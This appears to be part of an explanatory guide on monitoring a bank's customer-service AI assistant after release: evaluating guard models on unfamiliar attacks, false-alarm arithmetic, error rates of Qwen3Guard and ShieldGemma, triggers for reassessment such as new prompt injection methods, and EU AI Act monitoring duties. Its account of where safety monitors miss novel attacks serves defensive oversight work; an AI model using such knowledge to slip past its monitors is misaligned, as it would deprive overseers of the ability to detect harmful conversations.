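Testing a guard on unfamiliar data is difficult because hardly anyone knows everything it was trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid this problem by training their own monitors on a restricted set of data and testing them on seven sets of different failures. *When Benchmarks Lie* uses 18 datasets and proposes leaving a whole dataset out of training each time, then testing the detector on it. If the bank tunes its own filter, it can do something similar, for example by leaving every attack that uses merchants' names out of the tuning data and checking how many of them the filter catches.

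### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 10 of the bank's 10,000 conversations are harmful. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Real alarms: 90% of 10 = 9
- False alarms: 1% of 9,990 ≈ 100
- Total alarms: about 109, of which roughly 8% are real

The detector classifies about 99% of conversations correctly, but about eleven of every twelve alarms are false because there are 999 harmless conversations for each harmful one. If staff take five minutes over each alarm, they need about nine hours to check them all, and will probably get less careful as they go.

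The table shows how the result changes with the detector. The last two rows use Young's figures for Qwen3Guard, which wrongly classified 8.8% of harmless prompts.

| Detector | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 9 of 10 | 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |
| 90% caught, 1% wrongly flagged | 9 of 10 | 100 | 8% | 9 hours |
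| Qwen3Guard, familiar attacks | 9 of 10 | 879 | 1% | 74 hours |
| Qwen3Guard, new attacks | About 3 of 10 | 879 | 0.3% | 74 hours |

Qwen3Guard might do much better on simple questions about card fees than it did on Young's harmless prompts. The bank can find out by running the guard silently for a week and having staff check a sample of what it flags. If the figure of 879 alarms turned out to be realistic, the bank would need a different detector.

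A stricter judge model could check the alarms before staff see them. If it kept 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones, staff would read about 18 conversations, about 8 of them harmful. The bank would miss roughly one more harmful conversation, but staff would have far less to read.

This second check is unlikely to find the harmful conversation that the detector missed. That conversation is one of about 9,900 that raised no alarm, and a random sample of 200 has about a 2% chance of including it. For unconfirmed disputes, the code that checks every dispute avoids both missed cases and false alarms, as long as the bank's records are accurate.

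### Changes that should reopen the assessment

Some changes make the earlier assessment unreliable even if no alarm has gone off. The bank should list these changes before release and decide what each one requires.

| Change | Example at the bank | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Engineers compress the model to save money | All the tests, on the compressed version |
| New tool | The assistant can freeze a lost card | The description and questionnaire, then new tests for freezing the wrong card |
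| New user group | The bank opens the app to teenagers | The risk list and the severity ratings, then the tests that they affect |
| New attack method | Somebody publishes an attack disguised as a refund notice | The prompt injection test |
| New law | A state sets rules for chatbots that handle complaints | The legal review and any control it affects |
| New guard model or guard instructions | Engineers shorten the guard's prompt | The guard's error rates, on the bank's own messages |

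The last change is easy to overlook because customers can't see it. Young tested five of the guards with seven prompt templates. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point.

Small changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake on a help page, shouldn't need committee review. If every edit triggers a full assessment, staff will soon stop reporting them.

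People will learn new things about the bank's model even if the bank never changes it. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to watch for new variants of a model, changes to the *repositories* (the sites that distribute its files), new misuse techniques and newly reported vulnerabilities. A change to a repository might be a corrected file, a new licence or a warning from the developer. The bank won't receive any of these automatically, so it should name an engineer to check for them.

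Microsoft and NVIDIA also point out that attackers may act on the same information, so the bank should assess each report promptly. This is another reason to have controls that engineers can update quickly, such as filter rules. But a rushed rule can block genuine customers, so the engineers should first test each new rule on a saved set of harmless conversations. They should also be able to switch off a single tool without shutting down the whole assistant.

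### Legal duties to monitor in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* chapter requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Providers must collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. They must also include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

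That is only three months before 2 December 2027, when the main requirements begin to apply to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, the Act covers a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A major redesign can therefore bring an older system under the Act, which is another reason to reopen its assessment.

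The start date of the monitoring duty itself is less clear. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duties to monitor and to report serious incidents are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's legal tracker, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, therefore lists both duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products. This is odd because the monitoring is supposed to check compliance with requirements that don't apply to those products until 2028. A company that makes such a product should get legal advice before assuming it can wait.

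Providers generally report serious incidents to national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that some providers will report to the EU's AI Office instead, including those that build a system on their own general-purpose model.

In the EU, the bank would need a monitoring plan only if a new use, such as judging creditworthiness, made its assistant high-risk. The Act lets financial institutions add the plan to the monitoring they already do under EU financial services law, as long as the protection is equivalent. In the US, SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so the bank would have to decide for itself how often to review the assistant.
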